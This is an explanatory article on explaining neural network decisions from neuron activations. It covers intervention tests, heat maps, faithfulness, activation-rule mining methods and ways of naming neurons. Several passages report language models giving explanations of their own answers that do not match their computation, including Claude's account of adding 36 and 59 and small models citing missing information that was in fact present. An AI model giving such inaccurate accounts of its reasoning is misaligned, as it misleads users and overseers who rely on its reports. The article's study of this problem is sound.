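# Explaining neural network decisions to end users from neuron activations

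## What does it mean to explain a decision from activations?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that are adjusted during training, not on rules written by a programmer, so even its builders often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. The research field that tries to answer such questions is called interpretability or explainable AI. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human". One family of methods looks for those explanations in the numbers the network computes between input and output. Some of these methods are meant for end users, the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions but did not build it.

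A neuron is a small unit of calculation that takes the numbers earlier units produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before until the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for every possible label. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Training fixes the weights, while the activations differ from input to input. In an image network, a neuron typically has one activation for every position in the picture, and in a language model, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Researchers also use the word "activation" for the whole list of numbers at one layer. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *SUMMIT*, which presents a tool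 for displaying what image classifiers have learned, that modern networks commonly contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A user would therefore learn nothing from a printout of the raw values.

### A classifier with three neurons

A very small network makes the problem easier to see. Suppose it sorts photographs into living rooms and bedrooms, and its hidden layer has only three neurons, which respond to sofas, beds and windows. For one photograph the activations are sofa 0.9, bed 0.1 and window 0.8. The last layer turns them into two scores, and the higher score wins:

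living room = 2 × sofa − bed = 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7

bedroom = 2 × bed − sofa = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7

The network outputs "living room". Someone who looks only at the activations sees two large values and might well write, "a living room, because of the sofa and the window". An intervention checks this explanation by changing one activation and recomputing the scores.

| Change | Living-room score | Bedroom score | Answer |
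|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | −0.7 | living room |
| Sofa set to 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | bedroom |
| Window set to 0 | 1.7 | −0.7 | living room |
| Bed set to 0 | 1.8 | −0.9 | living room |

Removing the sofa flips the answer, while removing the window leaves both scores unchanged because neither formula contains it. The faint bed signal counted slightly against the answer, so removing it widens the gap between the scores from 2.4 to 2.7.

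Suppose living rooms tend to have bigger windows, so the window neuron fires strongly on 80 of every 100 photographs the network labels as living rooms and 40 of every 100 it labels as bedrooms. An explanation can then include several true statements that are easy to confuse.

Information about windows is *present* in the network, meaning that anyone with access to the activations can tell from them whether the photograph shows a window. Neurons in a real network have no labels, so researchers check for presence by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations.

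The window activation is also *correlated* with the decision. If the two labels are equally common, two out of three photographs with a strongly active window neuron get the label "living room" (80 out of 120). A program that searched the activations for patterns would find this correlation and could turn it into a rule.

Only the sofa, though, *causes* the decision on this photograph, in the sense that changing its activation changes the answer.

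Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such statements using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest is association, which covers both presence and correlation. The next is intervention: does changing A change B? The highest is the counterfactual: for this very input, would changing A have changed B? Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, that layer matters under the tested conditions, though there may still be other mechanisms. Each row of the toy network's table answers the counterfactual question for one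 photograph, but not for the next, which might show both a sofa and a bed.

According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), most research on activation patterns learns statistical correlations, either between patterns and inputs or between patterns and predictions. Such correlations can still be useful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend probes for auditing what a network encodes and for suggesting hypotheses, but warn against concluding that a network uses information because it encodes it. A network can carry leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

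The survey also cautions that a network may have been using a piece of information even if removing it changes nothing, because networks often hold backups. Suppose the toy network had two sofa neurons, both at 0.9, and the scores depended on the larger of them. Setting either one to zero would not change the answer, so a careless tester would conclude that sofas do not matter, even though setting both to zero would flip the answer.

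Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran the removal experiment on a real scene classifier with 365 labels. They set neurons to zero in a late layer of 512 and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from other scenes. The four neurons whose removal reduced accuracy most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a task where guessing gives 50%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%. When the researchers kept only those twenty and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. This is good causal evidence, and the neurons happen to match things a person would name, but the results are averages over many photographs. Explaining why the network gave a particular picture its label requires running the same test on that picture.

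Researchers can run the same kind of test on a single answer from a language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which much stronger models have since replaced. When the model was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, an internal pattern representing Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers swapped that pattern for the one representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

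### Heat maps and stated reasons

There are easier ways to get an explanation. The most common one for images is a heat map, which colours the parts of the input that most influenced the output. For the toy photograph, a good heat map would highlight the area of the sofa, but the viewer would supply the word "sofa". The same highlighted area would fit a network that responds to cushions, or to a certain shade of brown. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of explanation implicit, since the map is only a mask over the input and people construct the reason themselves. Bau and colleagues describe the difference as *where* versus *what*, since a heat map locates the evidence and the study of neurons tries to identify it.

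The difference matters most when a network relies on something unexpected. Hohman and colleagues examined a widely used image classifier that recognises the tench, a fish, with good accuracy. Among the features behind that label, they found one for hands holding a fish, presumably because anglers pose with their catch. A heat map might mark the fingers in one photograph, which a viewer could dismiss, but the internal feature shows a pattern across the whole class. They found it by counting strong activations and influential connections over many images, so it suggests a cause that an intervention could then confirm.

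Heat maps can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some methods' maps barely change when the network's weights do. But activations are hard to interpret too. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes that a picture of where a neuron is active may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise, and does not show how several concepts combine into a decision. This difficulty did not arise in the toy network because the names were supplied in advance.

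An even simpler option with a language model is to ask it, which produces a fluent answer and requires no access to the internals. Anthropic's researchers compared one such answer with the model's internal activity. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Internally, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. The explanation probably differed from the computation because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

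*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the general problem that a model's explanation of its own answer may not draw on whatever produced that answer. The model generates the explanation in a further run, which starts from the answer already given and could build a reasonable explanation from that answer alone. More transcripts will not settle the matter. When an explanation leaves out a known influence, the transcript looks the same whether the explaining run never used that influence or used it without mentioning it.

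In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates based on short profiles and list what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing information. Rastogi also took complaints that were true and added the missing fact to the profile. In one of three set-ups, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two set-ups showed no clear effect.

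A model's stated reasons do carry some information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help a second model predict what the first will do. They improved predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can predict behaviour well and still describe the calculation poorly. In the example of the carried 1, longhand addition correctly predicts the answer 95, although the model did not calculate it that way.

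### Faithful and merely convincing

An explanation that matches what the network computed is usually called *faithful*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with *plausible*, which means convincing to people. The explanation "a living room, because of the sofa and the window" is plausible, but half of it is unfaithful. "A tench, partly because of the hands" is faithful to the tench classifier but sounds like a mistake, and it is the explanation a developer would most want to have.

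Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction. The judge then rules based on a false belief about the program. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they draw the ethical conclusion that a reader of an explanation wants to understand the decision process and has no interest in being persuaded that the decision was right. A designer who optimises for persuasion therefore has a different goal from the reader.

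Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. People's success with a system does not show that its explanations are faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a text classifier comes with fake heat maps, which highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, although every map is false. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate evidence, with studies of readers to measure usefulness and tests against the model's computation to measure faithfulness.

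They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will be wrong for some inputs, so it makes sense to ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

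### Who needs the explanation

The requirements for an explanation depend on who will act on it. Developers want to find and repair faults, so a feature such as the hands around the tench gives them something to investigate. They can work with long lists of neurons and tentative labels because they can test each one in the network.

A doctor who receives a program's risk estimate for a patient must decide whether to follow it this time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user research, reports that such decision-makers need to make an informed decision with appropriate trust, which includes distrusting the program where it is wrong. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a healthcare case study, found that these experts often lack basic knowledge of AI, yet their work requires them to validate the system and rely on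 it. They therefore need explanations that are both accurate and comprehensible. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed advice simply because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believed.

Lay users mostly have to decide whether to use a system and how far to rely on it. The information they want for these decisions is less obvious than designers tend to assume. To identify it, *Information That Matters* (2024) reversed the usual procedure by letting participants ask their own questions about an algorithmic system and giving them spoken answers. Users are unlikely to ask for a ranking of neurons or input variables. Martens and colleagues' examples of incoherent explanations include giving a rejected loan applicant a technical chart of feature importances.

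A person affected by a decision may never have used the system, and needs grounds to contest the outcome or a way to change it. European law now protects part of this need. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts how a mobile phone operator in Austria turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarises this as a duty to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data were used in the decision.

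Those two words mean that the explanation must be faithful, and it must also name a cause if the person wants a different outcome next time. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal letter that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who believes the letter might stay in a job for years to improve their score, even though this would have no effect on it.

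## How are recurring activation patterns found?

The toy classifier was easy to explain because it had only three neurons, each with a label. One layer of a real image network has hundreds of unlabeled neurons, and a single photograph activates many of them. Researchers therefore look for activation patterns, which are sets of neurons that tend to be active together on some group of inputs. They then check which answers the network gives when each pattern appears. Several methods for finding these patterns come from data mining, where retailers use them to find products that customers buy together.

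### From activations to a table

Researchers first choose a layer, often a late one, because late layers respond to objects and their parts while early layers respond to edges and textures. They then run a dataset through the trained network and record the activations of every neuron in that layer for every image. A neuron in an image network, also called a filter or channel, has an activation at each position in the picture, and many methods reduce these to a single number. The maximum measures how strongly a feature appears anywhere in the picture, and the average also reflects how much of the picture it fills.

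The next step is to decide when a neuron counts as "on". The simplest rule counts any activation above zero, which treats faint and very strong responses alike. Other methods take only the strongest few neurons for each image, or require each neuron to reach some fraction of its own maximum. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. To explain the network's decisions, a last column must hold the label the network gave, even where that label is wrong.

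An algorithm then searches the table for sets of neurons that are often on together, discards most of these sets, and links the remaining patterns to answers.

### Support, confidence and lift

Suppose a network has sorted 1,000 photographs into 500 living rooms and 500 bedrooms, and two of its neurons, A and B, are both active for 400 of the photographs.

| | Living room | Bedroom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
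| A and B both on | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Not both on | 140 | 460 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The table suggests the rule "if A and B are on, then living room". Three numbers describe how good the rule is.

*Support* is the share of all images that have both the pattern and the label, here 360 out of 1,000, or 0.36. A rule with very low support may reflect a coincidence in a few images. Some authors count every image with the pattern, whatever its label, which would give 0.40.

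*Confidence* is the share of images with the pattern that also have the label: 360 out of 400, or 0.90.

*Lift* is the confidence divided by the label's overall frequency, here 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. Living rooms are 1.8 times as common among images with this pattern as in the whole set. A lift of 1 means the pattern and the label are unrelated.

Lift is needed because confidence depends on how common the label is. If the network had called 900 of the 1,000 photographs living rooms, a neuron that switched on at random would also reach a confidence of about 0.90, but its lift would be 1. For this reason, *BIRDNet* (2026), which presents a network built from mined rules, reports lift alongside precision (another name for confidence).

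As with the window neuron in the toy classifier, these numbers do not show that A and B cause the answer. If both respond to sofas, the table would look the same whether the last layer used both, used only A, or used neither and relied on a third sofa neuron, so only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

### Too many combinations

A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples, and the number of possible sets of any size has 155 digits. Checking every set for a pattern would produce a useless list, even with unlimited computing power. If each pair had a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about 1,300 meaningless pairs would pass. Real patterns would also appear many times, since ten neurons that always fire together form 1,013 different sets of two or more. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) report in *What's in the Box?* that conventional rule mining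 typically returns millions of rules even for small datasets.

Frequent-itemset mining reduces the work by setting a minimum support, which is the number of images in which a set of neurons must be on together. A set cannot have more support than any of its subsets, so once a pair falls below the minimum, the algorithm can skip every larger set that contains it. The Eclat algorithm stores a list of the images in which each neuron is on, and finds the support of a combination by counting the images that its neurons' lists have in common.

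In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) applied Eclat to two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, which each choose from 1,000 labels. They first made a heat map for each image and cut out the patches that mattered most to the prediction. For each patch, they listed the most strongly activated filters (for example, the top ten) and the predicted label. Eclat then searched these lists for sets of filters that appeared in at least half of a label's patches. The researchers allowed only rules that lead from filters to a label, ranked them by support times confidence, and kept the best ten for each label.

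Some of the filter sets belonged to several labels. One pair of filters in ResNet50 appeared for Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, which look alike. Another set grouped pictures of fish with two patches from ambulances, so a pattern may not match any category a person would use.

To test whether the filters they had found for each label mattered, the researchers switched them off and measured how often the network still recognised that label. They compared the result with switching off random filters and with an earlier method that Oramas helped develop.

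| Filters switched off per label | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 10 at random | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| About 10 from mined rules | 45.7% | 68.6% |
| About 5 from the earlier method | 50.5% | 69.7% |

Disabling the mined filters clearly reduces performance more than disabling random ones. But the earlier method achieved nearly the same drop with half as many filters, so frequent co-occurrence was not the most efficient way to find the important ones. ResNet50 also lost only 7.5 percentage points, so most of what it uses to recognise a label either lies outside the mined filters or is duplicated elsewhere in the network.

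### Choosing a set of rules that compresses the data

Ranking rules one at a time leaves many near-duplicates at the top of the list. Fischer and colleagues judge the whole set of rules together, using the minimum description length principle. The best set is the one that describes the table of ones and zeros in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to describe the rules themselves.

For example, suppose neuron B is on in 450 of 1,000 images. Listing those images takes about 988 bits. Suppose the receiver already knows which 420 images neuron A, in a neighbouring layer, is on in, and B is on in 400 of them. With the rule "if A, then B", the sender need only specify the 20 exceptions and the 50 other images in which B is on. That takes about 395 bits, plus a little for the rule. If A and B were unrelated, using the rule would take about 1,235 bits, more than listing the images directly,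 so the algorithm would leave it out. A rule that duplicates another also adds more bits than it saves.

The ExplaiNN algorithm allows for noise by letting a rule apply when only some of its neurons are on. This flexibility also lets one rule cover several alternative labels. There are too many possible sets of rules to try them all, so the algorithm starts with simple rules and merges them as long as doing so shortens the message. It first links labels to neurons in the last hidden layer, then links those neurons to the layer before.

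In a classifier with 1,000 labels, one rule connected seven breeds of dog, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih Tzu, to five neurons. Researchers can see what neurons respond to by generating an image that activates them strongly. The images for each of the five neurons alone were hard to interpret, but the image for all five together showed the kind of face these breeds share. Other rules separated huskies from malamutes, and one chain of rules suggested that the network had become tuned to side views of dogs, which were common in its training data.

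The researchers then cut the connections between each label and the neurons in its rules. Accuracy fell to zero for most labels, but fell much less when they cut the same number of random connections. The network's accuracy therefore depends on the connections in the rules, although random connections are a weak comparison because many of them contribute little. The method produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules per run and took up to six hours on the larger networks. A developer investigating a fault could manage that many rules and that long a wait, but both are far too much for an end user.

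### Grouping images by their activation profiles

Another approach keeps the activations as numbers and groups the images. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) treats a whole layer's activations as a profile of the image and looks for images with similar profiles. This can reveal combinations of moderate activations that a search for the strongest neurons would miss. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) also grouped activations this way, comparing images on both low-level and high-level information.

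Bäuerle and colleagues first average each neuron's activations over the image, so that an animal in the top corner counts the same as one at the bottom. They then divide by the neuron's largest absolute activation in the dataset. Otherwise a neuron with values up to 10 would outweigh one with values up to 1, though both might matter equally to the next layer. Finally, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds regions where many images' activation profiles lie close together. It does not require the number of groups in advance, and by default a group needs at least five images.

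The method produces a set of picture groups for each layer. In a small classifier, the researchers could trace a group of dog pictures back through a group of animal heads to a broader group of animals. In a late layer of a larger network, one group consisted of people holding fish. The researchers checked the training photographs of the tench and found that almost all showed a person holding the fish. This agrees with what Hohman and colleagues found in another network using a different method.

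The groups depend on how the activations are summarized, and can also depend on which images are sampled. In one early layer, averaging the activations split pictures with artificial white backgrounds into three groups. Adding the standard deviation put most of them into one group, and using the maximum mixed them with pictures that merely contained bright areas. A concept missing from the sampled images cannot appear in the groups. Eight machine-learning practitioners gave the groups similar names, but Bäuerle and colleagues warn that a name people agree on may not match what the network responds to. They designed the method for inspecting layers, not for explaining individual predictions.

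### Finding similar cases for a doctor

Similar profiles can also help explain a single prediction. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) presents a system for doctors who use a neural network to read brain scans. The system shows the doctor the network's prediction along with the labelled scans from an archive that the network processed most similarly to the patient's scan.

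Comparing hundreds of thousands of activations directly would be slow, so the system turns each scan into a short code. For every neuron, the researchers plotted how often each activation value occurred across scans with the same diagnosis. No plot had more than two peaks, and the researchers fitted each plot with a mixture of two bell curves. A new activation produces two bits, each showing whether it lies close to one of the peaks. The system joins the bits from all the neurons to form the scan's code. The distance between two scans is the number of bits that differ, so 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1.

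To measure whether the retrieved scans were similar, the researchers created cases with known subtypes. They added artificial textures, such as a chessboard pattern, to particular brain areas in scans of people without cognitive impairment. Each of two made-up diagnoses contained several subtypes with different textures. The network learned only to tell the diagnoses apart, which it did with 99.3% accuracy, and the researchers checked whether the retrieved scans came from the right subtype. Their score ranged from 0 to about 1 and gave the closest matches the most weight.

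With two subtypes per diagnosis, retrieval using the deepest layer examined scored 0.94 for one diagnosis and 0.87 for the other, compared with about 0.5 for random retrieval. With four subtypes, it scored 0.71 and 0.69, compared with about 0.25 for random retrieval. Heat maps of sample images suggested that where retrieval mixed up subtypes, the network was often not relying on the added texture. If so, these failures correctly reflected that the network treated those scans alike.

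This form of explanation suits doctors, who can compare scans without knowing what a neuron is. But it does not identify the feature the scans share, so a doctor may notice a resemblance that played no part in the prediction. No doctors took part in the evaluation, and real subtypes of disease are unlikely to be as distinct as a chessboard.

### Backbones that warn of mistakes

Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, look for what they call a backbone, a small connected set of neurons that is active for most members of a group. The group can be inputs that share a label or inputs that the network got wrong, such as dogs misclassified as cats.

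A useful summary of a group of inputs is the set of neurons that most of them activate. In one illustration, five inputs activate different subsets of eight neurons. Four of the neurons are each active for 80% of the inputs, and these form the summary. The other four are each active for only 20%. Neither the intersection nor the union of the subsets works as a summary, because no neuron is active for all five inputs, which leaves the intersection empty, and every neuron is active at least once, which makes the union the whole network.

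The algorithm first selects the neurons that are active for every member of the group. It then lowers this requirement by one input at a time until the selected neurons form a connected path through every layer. After that, it adds the next most frequent patterns until doing so worsens a score that balances coverage against false inclusions. On a network that detects birdsong, this took 12 minutes on average and covered nearly all the inputs, while a general-purpose optimiser given 24 hours covered about 60%.

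The researchers used backbones to catch errors. If a new input's activations resemble the backbone of wrong answers for the predicted label and not the backbone of correct ones, the system flags the answer as a probable mistake. On the birdsong network, this caught nearly two-thirds of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers. Because there were only two possible answers, the system could switch each flagged answer to the other one, which raised median accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%.

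It worked much less well on a network that recognised twelve people's faces with 60% accuracy, where it caught 21.4% of the errors and flagged 12.1% of the correct answers. That is about 86 justified warnings and 73 false alarms per 1,000 faces. Trying to correct the flagged answers lowered accuracy.

A reliable warning may be more useful to an end user than a list of neurons. Users can see from it when to double-check an answer, although it doesn't explain the answer.

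### Activation rules for graph networks

Some data come as graphs, which are points joined by links. In a molecule, for example, the points are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. A graph neural network computes a list of activations for each atom at every layer, and each further layer uses information from atoms one bond further away. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) presents INSIDE-GNN, a method that searches these lists for rules. Each rule is a set of activations, and a molecule matches the rule if at least one of its atoms has all of them above zero.

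The method favors rules that are surprising and short. A background model first estimates how likely each activation is to be on, based only on how active each atom and each position in the list are overall. A rule scores higher the less likely its matches are under that model. In the researchers' worked example, a rule with two activations matches two atoms in one graph and one atom in another. The method counts only the highest-scoring atom in each graph, which leaves four activations with probabilities of 0.72, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.47 under the model. Adding up their negative base-2 logarithms gives an information content of 3.13. The activation with probability 0.99 contributes almost nothing because it was nearly certain to be on under the background model.

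The method divides this by the rule's description length, which is 1 plus 0.6 for each activation in the rule. Here the length is 2.2, which gives a score of about 1.42. The method then subtracts the rule's score on graphs with the opposite label, which is zero in the example. After accepting a rule, it sets the probabilities of the matched activations to 1. A second rule describing the same activations would then score nothing for them, so the list does not fill up with duplicates.

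On six datasets, five of which contain real molecules, the method produced between 20 and 60 rules per network. The search took three minutes on the simplest dataset and more than two days on the largest. A decision tree given only the number of atoms that matched each rule could reproduce the network's answers 86% to 98% of the time, so the rules preserve much of the information behind the network's decisions.

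The researchers also tested explanations of individual predictions by deleting the part of the graph that a rule picked out. This changed the network's prediction far more than deleting the parts that competing methods selected, with average gains of over 200% against the best competitor. But for each graph they had chosen the rule whose deletion had the largest effect, which favours their method on this measure. In the reverse test, they kept only the selected part and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. An older method, GNNExplainer, did better on this test for every real dataset. The part that a single rule picks out therefore often matters to the prediction but isn't enough to produce it.

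A chemist cannot interpret a rule about activations 1 and 6, so the researchers searched for molecular fragments typical of the atoms that match it. In a network that predicts whether a substance causes mutations, some of these fragments were known toxic groups or parts of them.

### POEM: rules about sofas and beds

All of these rules begin with neurons, which mean nothing to most users. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2023) translates the neurons into named concepts before mining rules. For example, the rule "if sofa then living room" means that the network labels an image a living room if the image contains a sofa and the sofa influenced the prediction.

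POEM first matches each filter in the last convolutional layer to an object, part, material or colour that a second network can locate in the pictures. It then attributes a prediction to, say, a sofa only if the picture contains one, a filter matched to sofas contributed to the predicted label's score, and at least half of the area where that filter contributed lies on the sofa. To measure the contribution, POEM multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the score would change if the activation changed slightly.

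This produces a table like the one for neurons A and B, but with columns such as "bed", "sofa" and "stove". POEM drops concepts credited in fewer than 1% of images and keeps at most ten of the rest, because two of its three rule miners become very slow with more than fifteen concepts. One miner builds a decision tree, another picks the rules that are most informative about how the network distributes its labels, and the third balances brevity, confidence and support.

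Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022) had already demonstrated the tool's user interface in a shorter paper, also called *POEM*. For a network that classifies images of bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, the top rule was "if bed then bedroom". The screen showed a support of 19%, here counting every image credited with a bed, and a confidence of 99%. It also showed that 99% of the images that fitted the rule really were bedrooms. Users can open the images behind a rule, including those the network labelled differently. For the rule that links tiles to kitchens, these exceptions made up 14% of the images. Some exceptions may be mislabelled in the dataset.

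In the later paper, Dadvar and colleagues compared POEM with their own version of CNN2DT, an earlier method that credits an image with a concept whenever the concept's filter is strongly active. On the three kinds of room, only 63% of the concepts CNN2DT found appeared in an image credited with them, and it reported a bus in pictures of rooms without one. On coffee shops and restaurants it reported toilets, possibly because the filter also responded to cups. POEM scored 100% on this measure in both tests, but its design guarantees that score because it only credits concepts that are present in the picture.

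On the three rooms, CNN2DT's rules had an average confidence of 0.94, slightly above POEM's 0.89 to 0.91, even though over a third of CNN2DT's concepts were irrelevant. A filter can predict the network's answer very well even when it is labeled with the wrong concept, so a user can't judge from "94% confidence" whether the words in the rule are right.

Because POEM checks contributions, its rules come closer to describing causes than rules based on co-occurrence alone. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the researchers did not test what happens when the sofa is removed from the image. They suggest hiding parts of the image as future work. They also say the rules can build users' trust, but they did not test them on users.

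### Summit: a map of one label

A rule doesn't show how the network builds one feature from others. Summit, the tool Hohman and colleagues used to find that the network associated hands with the tench label, draws the connections between features as a graph. For each image of a class, it records the most active channels in each layer until they account for 3% of the layer's total activation. It then counts how many images each channel was recorded for.

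To find the links, Summit calculates how much each channel contributes to each channel in the next layer and records the five largest contributions. Counting these over all the images produces a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. A version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, then scores each channel by its own count and by its connections to other important channels. Summit keeps only the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

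The user sees each of these channels as a picture of what activates it. Channels that appear in more images have larger pictures, and stronger links have thicker lines. For the white wolf, detectors for fur, ears and eyes in early layers lead to detectors for faces and bodies in later layers. In one late layer, the strawberry has a few large pictures while the drum has many small ones, which suggests that the network recognises drums from a combination of features.

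The links come from the network's calculations, so they carry more information than a count of neurons that fire together. However, each link describes only one step and does not show how removing a channel would affect the answer. Summit also counts within a single class, without the comparison that lift provides. A channel that is strongly active for nearly every kind of image could therefore look important for all of them.

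### Newer work

*Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that extracts rules for each predicted label, or for correct and incorrect predictions. The rules use either the on/off states or the numerical values of neurons, and the tool can pass them on for formal proof. *ARM-Explainer* (2025) mines rules that link features of the input graph to a graph network's predictions, and reports their support, confidence and lift. These rules are easier to read than rules over activations, but they don't describe what happens inside the network.

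*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, examines a method that starts from features people have labelled in the images. The method trains a decision tree to predict from the activations whether a feature is present, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. Like a linear probe, such a rule shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but not that the network uses it.

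*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) works in the opposite direction, using decision trees to predict from the board position when a neuron will be on. The network is a small model, similar to a language model, trained on the board game Othello. A neuron counts as on when its activation is above a tenth of its maximum. Earlier research on the same network had found a neuron that follows such a rule. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. Interventions in that earlier research confirmed that some neurons in later layers help the network work out which moves are legal.

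*BIRDNet* builds its network from mined rules instead of searching a finished network. It looks for if-then relationships in the data, builds a layer in which each neuron stands for one of them, and repeats the process on that layer's outputs until it finds too few new rules. Every neuron in the first hidden layer therefore has a known meaning from the start. To find which class each neuron points to, *BIRDNet* measures that neuron's precision and lift on examples held back from training.

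## How does a pattern get a name that users understand?

Rules about neurons are of little use to end users until the neurons have names. POEM could only use the names of things a second network could locate in a picture. Other methods get names from people who look at what activates a neuron, from a large catalogue of concepts, or from a language model.

### Names from people

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, five people named the features that a network used to recognise twelve species of bird. The network layer being explained had 4,096 neurons, too many to name by hand, so the researchers trained a small extra network for each species. It compressed the 4,096 activations into five features and calculated the species' score as a weighted sum of them. The compressed version was about as accurate as the original, so it could replace the original in making decisions.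 In that case, an explanation based on the five features describes a calculation that the system performs.

For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, on average one to three features. They made a heat map of the image region behind each feature. Annotators saw all the heat maps for a species together, without knowing which feature each map came from, and sorted them into named groups such as "eye" or "closed wing". They could leave out maps that made no sense to them.

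The named groups give a summary that a non-expert can read. In one annotator's version, the explanation for 57% of the Laysan albatross pictures was "eye, closed wing", and for 88% of the black-capped vireo pictures it was just "eye". A bird expert could judge whether the eye is enough to identify a vireo or whether the network has learned an unreliable shortcut.

For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the heat maps unnamed, and most annotators could fully explain fewer than half of the pictures. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, which may indicate a problem with the classifier. The annotators largely agreed on which maps to skip. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did.

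Annotators agreed more on which heat maps belong together than on what to call them. To compare two annotators, the researchers matched the groups that shared the most heat maps. On average, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one group could match several smaller ones, as when one person's "wing" covered another's "open wing" and "body". Only 57% of the matched maps had equivalent names, although in 98% of cases one name at least covered part of the other.

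The names also matched the network's features only loosely. About two-thirds of the maps in a typical group came from a single feature, but only about half of the maps from a single feature ended up in the same group. "Eye" therefore names something people see in the pictures, and no single number in the network corresponds to it.

*User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) followed this up with a user study on two recognition tasks. Participants again needed only a few concepts to explain the network's decisions, and they agreed significantly with one another on both the concepts and the resulting summaries.

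### Names from a knowledge base

Concept induction, a technique from formal logic, automatically searches for a description that fits a set of example pictures but not a set of counterexamples. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene and has 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

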